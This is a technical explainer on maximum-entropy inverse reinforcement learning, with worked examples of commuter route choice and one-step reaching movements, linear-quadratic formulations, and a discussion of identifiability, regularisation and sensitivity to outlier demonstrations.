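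In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues converted the learned costs to seconds by fixing motorway driving at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds, however short it was. This conversion preserves the ratios between the costs but loses their overall scale. The ratios are enough for planning a route, but forecasting which routes drivers will take also requires the scale.

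Oddly, an inconsistent driver can reveal more than a consistent one. A commuter who takes the ring road every day shows only that a turn costs more than 40 seconds. Suppose instead that, over ten days, the commuter takes the ring road seven times, the back streets twice and the river road once. With two weights and three routes, the model can match these frequencies exactly:

- Ring road against back streets: −4w₁ + 6w₂ = ln(7/2)
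- Ring road against river road: 2w₁ + 3w₂ = ln 7

The solution is w₁ = 0.330 per minute and w₂ = 0.429 per turn, so one turn adds as much cost as 1.30 minutes (78 seconds) of travel. The estimate looks precise because the noise model converts the frequency of each deviation into a difference in cost, but it is fragile with so few trips. If one of the two days on the back streets had been on the river road instead, the estimate would have been 5.3 minutes per turn.

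### The same formula in economics

In dynamic discrete choice, economists arrive at these probabilities without assuming that people make mistakes. In their model, the driver always picks the best option, but knows things that the researcher can't see, such as a radio report of an accident. Each action's cost therefore has a visible part Q and a hidden part that varies from one occasion to the next. If the hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with one longer tail) of scale σ, then the probability of action a in state s is

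π(a|s) = exp(−Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(−Q(s,a′)/σ), summed over the available actions a′

Here Q(s,a) is the cost of the action itself plus the expected value of V at the next state, where

V(s) = −σ ln Σ exp(−Q(s,a)/σ)

On a road map with σ = 1, V(s) is −ln Zₛ, so these equations are the backward pass written in logarithms. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) compares the equations of the two fields and shows that the same reward and discount factor lead to the same behaviour in both. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, starts by proving that the two fields use the same model under different names.

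The two interpretations lead to different recommendations. If the commuter took the river road by mistake, a good navigation system should advise against it. If the commuter took it because of an accident on the ring road, the choice was right that day. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so route records alone are not enough to tell which is true. The economic account also makes a demanding assumption, that the hidden reasons are independent over time. This assumption fails if, for example, a driver knows about a month of roadworks and so has the same hidden reason every day.

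Rawat and Rust also question machine-learning researchers' frequent description of the entropy term as a sign that people value randomness for its own sake. They mention an alternative from Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information before a choice. That model covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences of decisions would mean tracking what the person has learned so far.

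### Which weights the behaviour can identify

The maximum-entropy distribution is always unique, but more than one set of weights may define it. If some combination of features has the same total on every possible trajectory, adding it to the cost doesn't change the distribution, because the extra term cancels between the numerator and Z.

The taxi features contain an example. If every road segment belongs to exactly one road type and one speed class, the miles by road type add up to the length of the trip, and so do the miles by speed class. Adding 10 to the weight of every road type and subtracting 10 from the weight of every speed class therefore leaves the cost of every route, and so the predictions, unchanged. This means the weight for a mile of motorway tells us little on its own, but the differences between road-type weights are still meaningful because the shift does not change them.

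Nearly redundant features cause a milder version of this problem. If minutes and miles almost always rise together, a wide range of weights fits the data about equally well, and small changes in the data can shift weight from one feature to the other.

Reward shaping is a redundancy of the same kind. It attaches an arbitrary number to each state, such as its height, and adds the change in that number to the reward. Gleave and Toyer prove that this leaves the maximum-entropy policy unchanged too, whatever the dynamics. Once σ is fixed, the maximum-entropy principle therefore removes the ambiguity about scale but not about shaping.

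Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward function that leads to a given policy. In terms of costs, a researcher can pick any number u(s) for each state and set

cost(s,a) = u(s) − γE[u(s′)] − σ ln π(a|s)

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Every cost function of this form reproduces the behaviour exactly. With u = 0, the cost of an action is simply minus the logarithm of its probability (times σ). Rawat and Rust use this case as a warning, because it fits any behaviour perfectly without separating what the person wants from how the environment works.

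*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, a 2025 paper, traces the economic explanation of the gap to Hotz and Miller. They showed in 1993 that choice probabilities determine the differences between the values of the available actions, but not the level of those values. With five actions in a state, the researcher observes four independent probabilities but must infer five costs, so one number per state remains undetermined.

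There are several ways to supply the missing numbers:

- **Known costs.** Economists often assume that they know the cost of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers could always stop, and the researchers set the payoff of stopping to zero. If the anchor is wrong, the model can still fit the data perfectly while its costs and its predictions for new situations are wrong.
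- **Few features.** A model with 22 weights cannot represent most of the possible choices of u. The shaping problem then arises only if some combination of the listed features acts like a shaping term.
- **Costs that depend only on the state.** Gleave and Toyer prove that such costs are identifiable up to a constant in some deterministic environments. One exception is a board on which every move leads from a white square to a black one or back. Without discounting, adding 1 to the cost of every white square and subtracting 1 from every black one has no effect on choices, because the changes cancel in pairs. Letting the person also stay put removes the exception.
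- **A second environment.** Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors does so as well. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how this works. The formula above has to give the same cost in both environments, and the resulting equations restrict the two sets of u.

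Some what-if questions have the same answer under every cost function that fits. If the city closes one of several roads, shaping still adds the same amount to each remaining route, so these cost functions still make the same prediction. But if roadworks redirect a slip road to another street, cost functions that agreed before can disagree, because the learned cost of taking the slip road may include an amount that shaping assigned to the old street. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of what-if questions have robust answers.

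### Weights that run to infinity

Sometimes no finite weights match the demonstrations. If the driver in the three-route example never makes an extra turn, the demonstrated average is zero extra turns. At any finite weight, the model gives every route a positive probability, so its expected number of extra turns is above zero. The gradient therefore stays positive and the weight keeps growing. The no-turn route has a probability of 99.3% at w = 5 and 99.995% at w = 10. This happens easily with small samples, for example when none of the recorded trips includes a hard left turn.

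With several features, a weight can even take an implausible sign. A commuter who uses the ring road on four days out of five and strays onto the river road on the fifth averages 20.4 minutes and 2.6 turns. The only distribution that matches these averages gives the back streets zero probability. The model can approach it only by making the back streets ever more costly while keeping the river road a fixed amount worse than the ring road. Because the back streets are the fastest route and have the most turns, the weight on turns goes to plus infinity and the weight on minutes to minus infinity, which implies that the commuter prefers longer journeys when the number of turns is the same.

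If the researcher knows that nobody wants a longer commute, one remedy is to forbid negative weights. The best fit then has a weight of zero on minutes and 0.575 on turns, and it gives the ring road a probability of 83%, the river road 15% and the back streets 3%. The expected number of turns still matches the demonstrations, but the expected time is 20.2 minutes instead of the demonstrated 20.4. In general, under this restriction the expected count of each cost feature must be no higher than the demonstrated count, rather than exactly equal to it.

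The more common remedy is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that gives one such penalty a clear meaning. Suppose the researcher lets each expected count differ from the demonstrated average by up to εₖ, to allow for sampling error. Maximising entropy under these looser constraints is equivalent to maximising

ℓ(w) − Σₖ εₖ|wₖ|

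With a tolerance of 0.1 turns, the driver who never turns gets a weight of 2.38 instead of infinity, and the no-turn route gets a probability of 91%. The same tolerance lowers the weight in the original example from 0.834 to 0.640, which makes that driver look less consistent than the demonstrations suggest. If the tolerance is half a turn or more, the weight is zero.

The tolerances need not grow much as the researcher adds features, because the bound on sampling error that Ziebart and colleagues use depends only on the logarithm of the number of features. When features are redundant, different sets of weights fit the demonstrations equally well. A penalty can also select one of these sets, but which one it selects depends on the form of the penalty and the units of the features.

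## The linear-quadratic form

The formula p(ξ) = exp(−w·f(ξ))/Z holds when each action has only one possible outcome, but many things that people control are less predictable. A gust can push a helicopter sideways, and people's hands rarely land exactly where they aimed. Positions and speeds also vary continuously, so the researcher can't list every state.

In the linear-quadratic form, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus random noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. These assumptions reduce the method to a few matrix calculations. Because of the noise, the method must maximise causal entropy instead of the entropy of whole trajectories.

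### Why random outcomes need causal entropy

Ziebart's 2008 paper handled random outcomes with an approximation. It multiplied the usual exponential by the probability of everything that happened by chance along the way:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(−w·f(ξ)) × the product of P(s′|s,a) over the steps of ξ

Suppose a driver chooses each morning between the ring road, whose cost never changes, and a tunnel. The tunnel costs 2 less than the ring road on half of all mornings and 2 more on the other half, and the driver can't tell which until it is too late to turn back. Only differences in cost matter, so we can set the ring road's cost to 0. The tunnel's average cost is then also 0, and a driver who goes by average cost should take each route half the time.

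The approximation instead gives the tunnel a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76 and the ring road a weight of e⁰ = 1, so the predicted probability of taking the tunnel is 3.76/4.76, or 79%.

The error arises because, under the formula, the driver can effectively choose to be lucky. In the distribution above, 98% of the tunnel trips fall on good mornings, although only half of all mornings are good. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, describe this as an agent that accepts a penalty to ignore the true odds. Here the penalty is ln 2, or 0.69, and the resulting outcome is better by 2. The size of the possible loss hardly affects the choice. If a bad morning in the tunnel had a cost of 100 instead of 2, the driver would still take the tunnel 79% of the time under the approximation. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the same error with a shortcut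 that goes badly wrong half the time.

The 2010 paper removed the flaw by maximising a different quantity, causal entropy:

H = E[−Σₜ ln π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)]

Each term measures how unpredictable an action is to someone who knows only what has happened so far. Two more familiar measures fail here. The entropy of whole trajectories equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the world's outcomes, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Even with no features to match, the driver would take the tunnel two-thirds of the time, only because the traffic there is random. The entropy of the actions given all the states, including later ones, assumes that the driver already knows about the jam in the tunnel when choosing a road.

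### The softened Bellman recursion

The researcher now maximises causal entropy subject to feature matching, taking the probabilities of the world's outcomes as given. The solution has a form that can be computed from the last step backwards:

Qₜ(s,a) = cost(s,a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Vₜ(s) = −ln Σ exp(−Qₜ(s,a)), summed over the available actions

πₜ(a|s) = exp(Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s,a))

These are the equations of dynamic discrete choice with σ = 1. They are also a softened version of Bellman's equation, the standard recursion of optimal control, with V equal to the soft minimum of the Q values, −ln Σ exp(−Q), instead of their true minimum. For two actions that cost 3 and 10, the soft minimum is 2.999, almost the same as the true minimum. For two actions that both cost 3, it is 2.31, because a second good option lowers the soft minimum.

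In the tunnel example, Q is 0 for both routes, so each has a 50% probability. If a bad morning has a cost of 100, Q for the tunnel is 49 and the driver almost never takes it.

The 2008 approximation replaces E[V] in the first equation with −ln E[exp(−V)]. By Jensen's inequality, this quantity is never larger than E[V], and is strictly smaller whenever the outcomes differ in value. The approximation therefore underestimates the cost of every risky action, but the two methods agree when the outcome is certain.

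The rest of the method changes little. The gradient is still the expected feature counts minus the demonstrated ones. Maximum causal entropy still guarantees the smallest worst-case expected loss, now for a forecaster who sees each state only as it occurs. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the 2008 approach lacks this guarantee when outcomes are random.

Recorded costs also depend on luck, however. If the driver used the tunnel on ten mornings and found it clear on eight, the recorded costs are lower than the driver could have expected, and perhaps lower than any policy could achieve on average. The theory avoids this problem by computing the demonstrations' feature counts from the driver's choices and the known odds, so that chance outcomes are not mistaken for preferences.

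Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated game of pursuit and evasion. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. Each agent had its own probability, between 0.2 and 1, of succeeding when it tried to move. For each of six settings of the game, the researchers trained both models on five runs of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal-entropy model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. This result is more persuasive because the agents did not follow either model's assumptions about noise; they played optimally for a planning horizon drawn at random.

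### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

Control engineers usually call an action a control and write it as u. The linear-quadratic form assumes that

s′ = As + Bu + ε

where A and B are known matrices and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. For a cart on a track, s could hold the cart's position and velocity, and u could be a push. A then says how the cart coasts, and B says how a push changes its motion.

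To write the cost compactly, stack the control and the state in one vector z = (u, s). The cost of a step is

zᵀMz = Σ Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j

M is a symmetric matrix. The right-hand side shows that this is still a weighted sum of features. The features are the squares and products of the entries of z, and the cost weights are the entries of M. Feature matching therefore becomes

E[Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ] = the demonstrations' average of Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ

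The average of a square or product is called a second moment. An imitator that matches all of the demonstrators' second moments has the same expected cost as they do for every matrix M, by the same argument as for turns and minutes.

Second moments don't determine averages. A person who always applies a control of 3 and a person who alternates between 3 and −3 have the same average square, 9. Researchers usually add a constant 1 to the state so that the products include u × 1, and matching them also matches the average control. The constant also allows a target g other than zero, because (s − g)² expands into a square, a linear term and a constant.

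Tasks with a goal state g often have a separate cost for the final state, (s − g)ᵀF(s − g), where F is a second weight matrix. The method learns F the same way as M.

### The backward recursion and the Gaussian policy

With a continuous control, the sum in the soft minimum becomes an integral. An integral over every possible control sounds harder than a sum over a few turnings, but here it has an exact solution. Suppose that V at step t + 1 is quadratic, sᵀDₜ₊₁s plus a constant. (Take the target to be zero, or absorb it with the constant 1.) Substituting As + Bu + ε for the next state gives a Q that is quadratic in the control and the state, with these blocks:

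Cᵤᵤ = Mᵤᵤ + BᵀDₜ₊₁B

Cᵤₛ = Mᵤₛ + BᵀDₜ₊₁A

Cₛₛ = Mₛₛ + AᵀDₜ₊₁A

The noise only adds a constant. Completing the square in u then gives

Q = (u + Ks)ᵀCᵤᵤ(u + Ks) + sᵀDₜs + constant

where K = Cᵤᵤ⁻¹Cᵤₛ and

Dₜ = Cₛₛ − CᵤₛᵀCᵤᵤ⁻¹Cᵤₛ

The probability of a control is proportional to exp(−Q), which is a Gaussian curve in u. So the policy is

u ~ N(−Ks, ½Cᵤᵤ⁻¹)

Integrating over u leaves sᵀDₜs plus a constant, so V is quadratic at step t too. The recursion starts with D = F at the last step and runs back to the first.

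The mean control, −Ks, matches that of an ordinary optimal controller under the same costs, because the recursion for D is the same as the linear-quadratic regulator's. The covariance is half the inverse of Cᵤᵤ, the control block of the cost-to-go (the cost of this step and everything after it). A large entry in this block means that deviating in that direction raises the cost sharply, so the model predicts little scatter there. For example, a person threading a needle may wobble freely along the thread but hardly at all across it.

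All this requires Cᵤᵤ to be positive definite, which means any departure from the best control raises the cost-to-go. If some direction lowered the cost, the exponential would grow without limit along it and the integral would be infinite. The condition applies to the whole block at every step and does not require each weight in M to be positive.

Published formulas differ in sign. The 2010 paper uses rewards rather than costs, so its matrices are the negatives of the ones here. It also omits the direct cost of the control from one expression for the control block, although the matrix just above that expression includes that term.

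Learning the weights takes a forward pass as well. If the state at one step is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, the mean at the next step is (A − BK)μ and the covariance is

(A − BK)S(A − BK)ᵀ + ½BCᵤᵤ⁻¹Bᵀ + Σ

The three terms are the scatter carried over from the previous step, the scatter in the person's control and the noise of the world. The expected second moments follow directly, since each one is a covariance plus a product of means. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is then

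∂ℓ/∂M = E[Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ] − the demonstrations' average of Σₜ zₜzₜᵀ

The formula for F is the same, with (s − g)(s − g)ᵀ at the final step in place of zzᵀ.

Each pass needs only one set of matrix updates per time step. By comparison, a grid with ten levels for each of nine state variables (three positions, three velocities and three accelerations) would have a billion cells.

### One step worked by hand

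A person starts 10 units from a target at zero and makes a single movement u, which ends at 10 + u. The cost is

a(10 + u)² + bu²

The weight a applies to the squared distance left over and b to the squared effort. Completing the square gives

(a + b)(u + 10a/(a + b))² + constant

The control is therefore Gaussian, with mean −10a/(a + b) and variance 1/(2(a + b)).

Feature matching requires the model to reproduce the demonstrations' averages of (10 + u)² and u². The difference between these two features is 100 + 20u, so matching both means matching the average control ū exactly. Once the average of u and the average of u² both match, the variance v must match too. This gives two equations for the two weights:

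a/(a + b) = −ū/10

1/(2(a + b)) = v

Suppose half the demonstrated controls are −8.5 and half are −9.5. Their average of −9 gives a/(a + b) = 0.9, and their variance of 0.25 gives a + b = 2. The weights are therefore a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, a ratio of 9 to 1.

In this example, the ratio of the weights depends only on the average control, and their overall size depends only on the scatter. Controls of −8.9 and −9.1 would give a = 45 and b = 5, again a ratio of 9 to 1. Demonstrations that are poor in other ways can change the ratio as well. The positive-definite condition requires only that a + b be above zero, so one weight can be negative. Controls of −10 and −11, which overshoot on average, give a = 2.1 and b = −0.1, as if the person preferred more effort.

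Gradient ascent reaches the same answer if the steps are small enough. Starting from a = b = 1, the model predicts an average control of −5, and both features have an expected value of 25.25. The demonstrations average 1.25 for squared remaining distance and 81.25 for squared effort. The gradient is therefore 24 for a and −56 for b, which correctly raises the weight on distance and lowers the weight on effort. But adding the full gradient would give a = 25 and b = −55. Their sum is negative, so the distribution would no longer exist. An implementation has to check that a + b stays positive and shorten the step if it doesn't.

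Under the learned weights, the two recorded controls both cost 18.5, and the best control, −9, costs 18. The gap of 0.5 arises because, in the linear-quadratic form, the model's scatter always adds exactly half a unit of cost per control dimension per step. The demonstrations have the same second moments as the model, so their average cost exceeds the optimum by the same amount. Fitting scales the weights to produce this gap however careful or careless the demonstrators are, so a learned cost of 18.5 means little on its own.

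The exact match of the average control depends on everyone starting from the same place and moving once. Suppose people start at 10 or −10 equally often, and their average controls are −9 from the first position and 7 from the second. The difference between the two features is now s² + 2su, so the model matches the average of s × u instead of the average of u. It predicts controls of −8 and 8, which average 0, while the demonstrated controls average −1. Adding a constant to the state would fix this example, but over many steps the model still matches only totals and can be wrong about the average control at any particular step.

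The one-step case also shows how the 2008 approximation would weaken a controller. If random noise with variance 1 disturbs the final position, with a = 1.8 and b = 0.2 as before, the average control is still −9 under causal entropy but −6.6 under the approximation. The control is smaller because the approximation treats the noise as something a person can rely on to move them part of the way.

### Flying a simulated helicopter

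In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the linear-quadratic form on simulated helicopter hovering. They added noise to the actions of an optimal controller and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. They then learned costs from these flights, computed the best controller for the learned costs and evaluated it under the original costs. The controller learned with maximum causal entropy did better than the noisy flights, while the one learned with maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes those flights optimal.

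They also state that the controller can never do worse than the demonstrations on the true cost. The learned policy has the same second moments as the demonstrations, and removing its random scatter leaves the average path unchanged and can only reduce the variation around it. The expected cost therefore falls or stays the same for any true quadratic cost that is never negative. In the one-step example, always choosing −9 instead of alternating between −8.5 and −9.5 lowers the cost by 0.25 × (a + b), whatever the person's true a and b are.

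This improves on plain feature matching, which only matches the demonstrators' performance. But the improvement comes entirely from removing scatter, which was the only fault in the helicopter flights. Demonstrations from a pilot who always drifted to the left would be a harder test.

### Predicting where a movement will end

Most published uses of the linear-quadratic form try to work out what a person is reaching for before they get there. The calculation resembles the one for a taxi's destination. For each possible goal g, the model gives a probability for every control seen so far, and Bayes' rule combines them:

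P(g | movement so far) ∝ P(g) × the product of π(uₜ | sₜ, g) over the steps so far

Ziebart, Dey and Bagnell (2012), in *Probabilistic Pointing Target Prediction via Inverse Optimal Control*, applied this to a computer cursor. An interface that knows which icon a user is heading for can make it easier to hit, for example by enlarging it. Simple rules such as "the nearest icon" often fail when many icons are close together. The researchers treated past cursor movements as approximate solutions to a control problem and used the learned model to predict targets more accurately. (A later cursor study, from 2022, uses similar movements to test subdominance.)

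*An Optimal Control Model of Mouse Pointing Using the LQR* (Fischer, 2020) provides some evidence that a quadratic cost is a reasonable description of how people move a mouse. The model assumes that users minimise both their distance from the target and their movement's jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). On 7,702 movements by 12 users, it fitted significantly better than two classical models of pointing. This supports using a quadratic cost to describe average movements, but it doesn't test whether the scatter around them follows the maximum-entropy formula.

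In 2015, Monfort, Liu and Ziebart applied the linear-quadratic form to hand movements in three dimensions in *Intent Prediction and Trajectory Forecasting via Predictive Inverse Linear-Quadratic Regulation*. They used CAD-120, a set of 120 depth-camera videos of people doing things like making cereal and taking medicine. They divided the videos into nine kinds of short movement, such as reaching, pouring and placing, and learned separate weights for each kind. The state had ten entries: the hand's position, velocity and acceleration in three dimensions, plus the constant 1. The control was the hand's velocity.

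The weights in M applied only to velocities and accelerations, and those in F only to the distance between the final position and the goal. The model therefore learned how people move without learning where the cups stood in the training videos.

The recursion runs backward from the end of a movement, so it requires an estimate of when the movement will end. Monfort and colleagues estimated this by dividing the distance left to each candidate target by the average distance the hand covers per step. They also gave the model prior probabilities that favoured nearby targets and common sequences of movements, and ruled out movements that did not fit what the hand was holding. The accuracy figures therefore reflect these additions as well as the learned costs.

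Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, used the same model but chose weights that maximized the probability of the correct goal given part of a movement, rather than the probability of the recorded movements. This objective is not concave, so they started the optimization from weights learned in the usual way. Besides CAD-120, they used recordings of 18 people who steered a robot's arm towards hanging balls.

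The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the model has processed part of the movement. "Boundaries" are the points where one movement ends and the next begins.

| Share of movement seen | CAD-120, usual training, boundaries known | CAD-120, usual training, boundaries unknown | CAD-120, goal training | Robot arm, usual training | Robot arm, goal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
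| 20% | 80.9 | 66.7 | 81.8 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 40% | 82.5 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| 60% | 84.1 | 76.1 | 90.1 | 64.3 | 92.8 |
| 80% | 90.4 | 77.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The early predictions matter most, because by the end of the movement the hand has already reached its target. An accuracy of about 80% after a fifth of the movement is useful to a robot that has to keep out of the way. But the 2015 test set had only 63 movements, so the rise from 80.9% to 84.1% is only two more correct predictions.

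Monfort and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier method, which scored 86.0% with known boundaries and 68.2% without them after seeing complete movements. The comparison is only rough because the earlier method was tested on the original dataset, whereas Monfort and colleagues had merged the "moving" category into whatever followed it, split "opening" in two and dropped the movements with no goal. Their advantage in speed is clearer, as the model processed all 63 test movements in 1.05 seconds on a laptop processor and took less than an hour to train.

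Goal training made the largest difference for the robot arm, where accuracy at 60% of the movement rose from 64.3% to 92.8%. Guessing the nearest ball scored 58.6% at that point, so the usual training was only slightly better. The gains on CAD-120 are harder to judge because the figures Gaurav and Ziebart give for the usual training are identical to those in the 2015 paper, which divided the videos into movements differently.

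The weights that best explained how people moved were not the best for predicting their goals. Training the weights to predict goals improves those predictions but gives a researcher less reason to interpret the weights as the person's own trade-offs.

### When the person cannot see the whole state

So far the person has known the state exactly. Suppose instead that someone in the one-step example, with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, thinks the starting distance is 8 when it is 10. They apply a control of −7.2, which is right for a distance of 8. A researcher who assumes the person knew the true distance will infer a/(a + b) = 0.72, which makes a/b about 2.6 instead of 9, and conclude that the person cares much less about reaching the target than they do.

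*Predictive Inverse Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Systems* (Chen and Ziebart, 2015) extended the method to people who see the state only partly or through noise. In ordinary control of such systems, the best controller estimates the state from everything it has observed and then acts as if the estimate were correct. Chen and Ziebart established close connections between this rule and their model's predictions, and reported benefits on synthetic and real data. The linear-quadratic assumptions greatly simplify inference, which is complicated enough in general partly observed problems to have limited earlier methods.

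The 2010 paper had already included a small problem of this kind without the linear-quadratic form. A simulated mechanic had to find out why a car would not start, and each test or repair had a cost to the owner, a profit for the mechanic and a duration. The causal-entropy model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

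### When more data recovers the true cost

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. In the one-step case, the estimated weights are consistent if people's actions vary exactly as the model assumes and the researcher measures everything accurately, because the sample average and variance then approach their true values.

With several steps, reward shaping is again possible, here in quadratic form. For any symmetric matrix P, we can add the change in sᵀPs to the cost of every step and subtract P from the final-cost matrix F. Like any shaping, this leaves the policy unchanged, so the original and shaped cost functions fit any amount of data equally well.

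Restricting the weights can remove this ambiguity. In the CAD-120 model, F covers only positions, so P can cover only positions. If the next position is s + u, sᵀPs changes by 2sᵀPu + uᵀPu. The first term multiplies position by velocity, and M excludes such products, so P must be zero. Monfort and colleagues introduced the restriction to make the model work for targets in new places, but it also makes the weights easier to interpret.

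Measurement error is a separate problem, and its effect depends on what the researcher mismeasures. If people again have weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and the researcher records their controls with an independent error of variance 0.25, the apparent variance doubles. The estimated weights halve to 0.9 and 0.1, but their ratio is still 9 to 1. Errors in the starting positions change the ratio. If people start at 10 or −10, and the researcher records the controls correctly but the starting positions with a typical error of 3, the recorded starts have an average square of 109 instead of 100, while their average product with the controls does not change. The estimate of a/(a + b) therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.83, and the ratio falls to about 4.7 to 1. Collecting more data makes the estimates more precise but does not remove the bias.

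Zhang, Li and Hu (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Finite-Horizon Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator under Noisy Output*, account for measurement noise when estimating the cost. If the researcher observes the starting states, the method uses risk minimisation, choosing the cost that minimises the expected prediction error. If the starting states are hidden, it assumes that they and the noise are Gaussian and uses a maximum-likelihood procedure that alternates between estimating the hidden states and updating the cost.

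## How imperfect demonstrations change the learned weights

Researchers often choose maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning because their demonstrations are imperfect. Ziebart and colleagues presented it in 2008 as "a principled method of dealing with" noisy and imperfect behaviour. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) write in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method "handles expert suboptimality" because it models a distribution over trajectories instead of assuming that the expert acts optimally. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also presents it as a way to account for variability in expert behaviour.

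Inconsistent demonstrations do not make the problem of recovering cost weights unsolvable. If every trip a commuter took had to be optimal, one careless trip by the river road would force the commuter's weights to zero. Under the maximum-entropy model, that trip only makes the data less likely.

Even when the fitting problem has a solution, the learned weights can be wrong. They match the person's own weights only if the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann noise model, and the fitting procedure does not detect when the mistakes depart from that model.

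### What the noise model assumes about mistakes

The model assumes that all demonstrators share one set of weights, that mistakes become exponentially rarer as their cost rises, and that two mistakes with the same cost are equally likely. Each assumption is easy to test on the one-step example, in which a person 10 units from a target makes a single movement, and the cost is a times the squared remaining distance plus b times the squared effort. People with a = 1.8 and b = 0.2 make movements that average −9, with a variance of 0.25.

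Suppose half the demonstrators have these weights and the other half have a = b = 1, so that their movements average −5 with the same variance. The pooled movements average −7 with a variance of 4.25. The fitted weights then have a ratio of 2.3 to 1, which matches none of the demonstrators, and a + b is 0.12, although it is 2 for every demonstrator. Clusters like these also affect where the learned distribution peaks. Some versions of the method relax part of the assumption that demonstrators share one reward and one noise level. A baseline in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives demonstrators different noise levels but still a single reward.

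The exponential assumption makes the model underestimate how often real drivers make large mistakes, such as getting lost. The weight fitted to the commuter's ten days of trips is 0.330 per minute. At that weight, a trip that takes 40 minutes longer than usual, with the same number of turns, is 540,000 times less likely than the usual trip, which means it would happen less than once in a thousand years of daily commuting.

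*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also objects that a person can follow the model perfectly only by estimating the value of every action perfectly, so the model does not describe someone with limited reasoning ability. Rawat and Rust call the equivalent assumption in economics restrictive and say it is popular because it saves a lot of computation.

The remaining assumption is that mistakes are not biased in one direction. With a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, movements of −6 and −12 both have a cost of 36, so the model makes them equally likely. The model does not fit a person who sometimes overshoots but never undershoots. Psychologists have documented many such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much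 they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

### How one bad demonstration moves the weights

Since f̄ in the gradient E[f] − f̄ is a plain average, demonstration i contributes

(E[f] − f(ξ̃ᵢ)) / N

to the gradient. Nothing in this expression limits how hard one demonstration can pull. The further its feature counts are from what the model expects, the more it moves the weights, much as one very large number can move an average but hardly affects a median.

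With a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, the model expects a squared distance of 1.25 and a squared effort of 81.25. The table shows the pull of different demonstrations on each weight, before dividing by N:

| Movement | Squared distance left | Squared effort | Pull on a | Pull on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8.5 | 2.25 | 72.25 | −1 | +9 |
| −9.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | +1 | −9 |
| −12 | 4 | 144 | −2.75 | −62.75 |
| −20 | 100 | 400 | −98.75 | −318.75 |

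Values of −8.5 and −9.5 pull the effort weight equally hard in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. An overshoot of −12 pulls seven times as hard as either value, and an overshoot of −20 pulls 35 times as hard.

In 2022, Ziebart criticized his own method, writing with co-authors that its Boltzmann noise model makes it "particularly sensitive to low quality outlier demonstrations", which often do not reflect the trade-offs in good ones. The 2008 paper's bound on sampling error assumes that the features are bounded in size. The researchers also cleaned the Pittsburgh taxi data, so their good results are weak evidence of how well the method works on raw recordings.

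To see the effect on the fitted weights, take two demonstrations at −8.5 and two at −9.5, and add one overshoot of −12. The overshoot leaves more distance and takes more effort than any of the other four, so all four Pareto-dominate it. Nobody with positive weights would prefer it. The fit nevertheless changes a great deal:

| Overshoots added to the four good demonstrations | Average movement | a | b | a + b | Ratio of a to b |
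|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.0 | 1.800 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | −9.6 | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.30 | 24 to 1 |
| 2 | −10.0 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.23 | effort is free |
| 4 | −10.5 | 0.221 | −0.011 | 0.21 | effort is desirable |

The overshoot raises the average squared effort in the demonstrations from 81.25 to 93.8. The model cannot represent accidents, so the fit accounts for the extra effort by lowering the cost weight on effort.

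Overshoots also make the learned behaviour worse. With one overshoot, the best movement under the learned weights is −9.6. Under the original weights, this movement has a cost of 18.72, compared with 18.5 for each of the four good demonstrations. A controller that acts on the learned weights is therefore worse than four of the five demonstrations. With four overshoots, the best movement is −10.5, which leaves the same distance as −9.5 but takes more effort, so half of the good demonstrations dominate it.

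Ziebart and colleagues (2022) illustrate the same problem with a diagram of two cost features. Adding poor demonstrations to good ones moves the learned behaviour along the Pareto frontier, where neither feature can be reduced without increasing the other, to a point that serves the good demonstrators less well.

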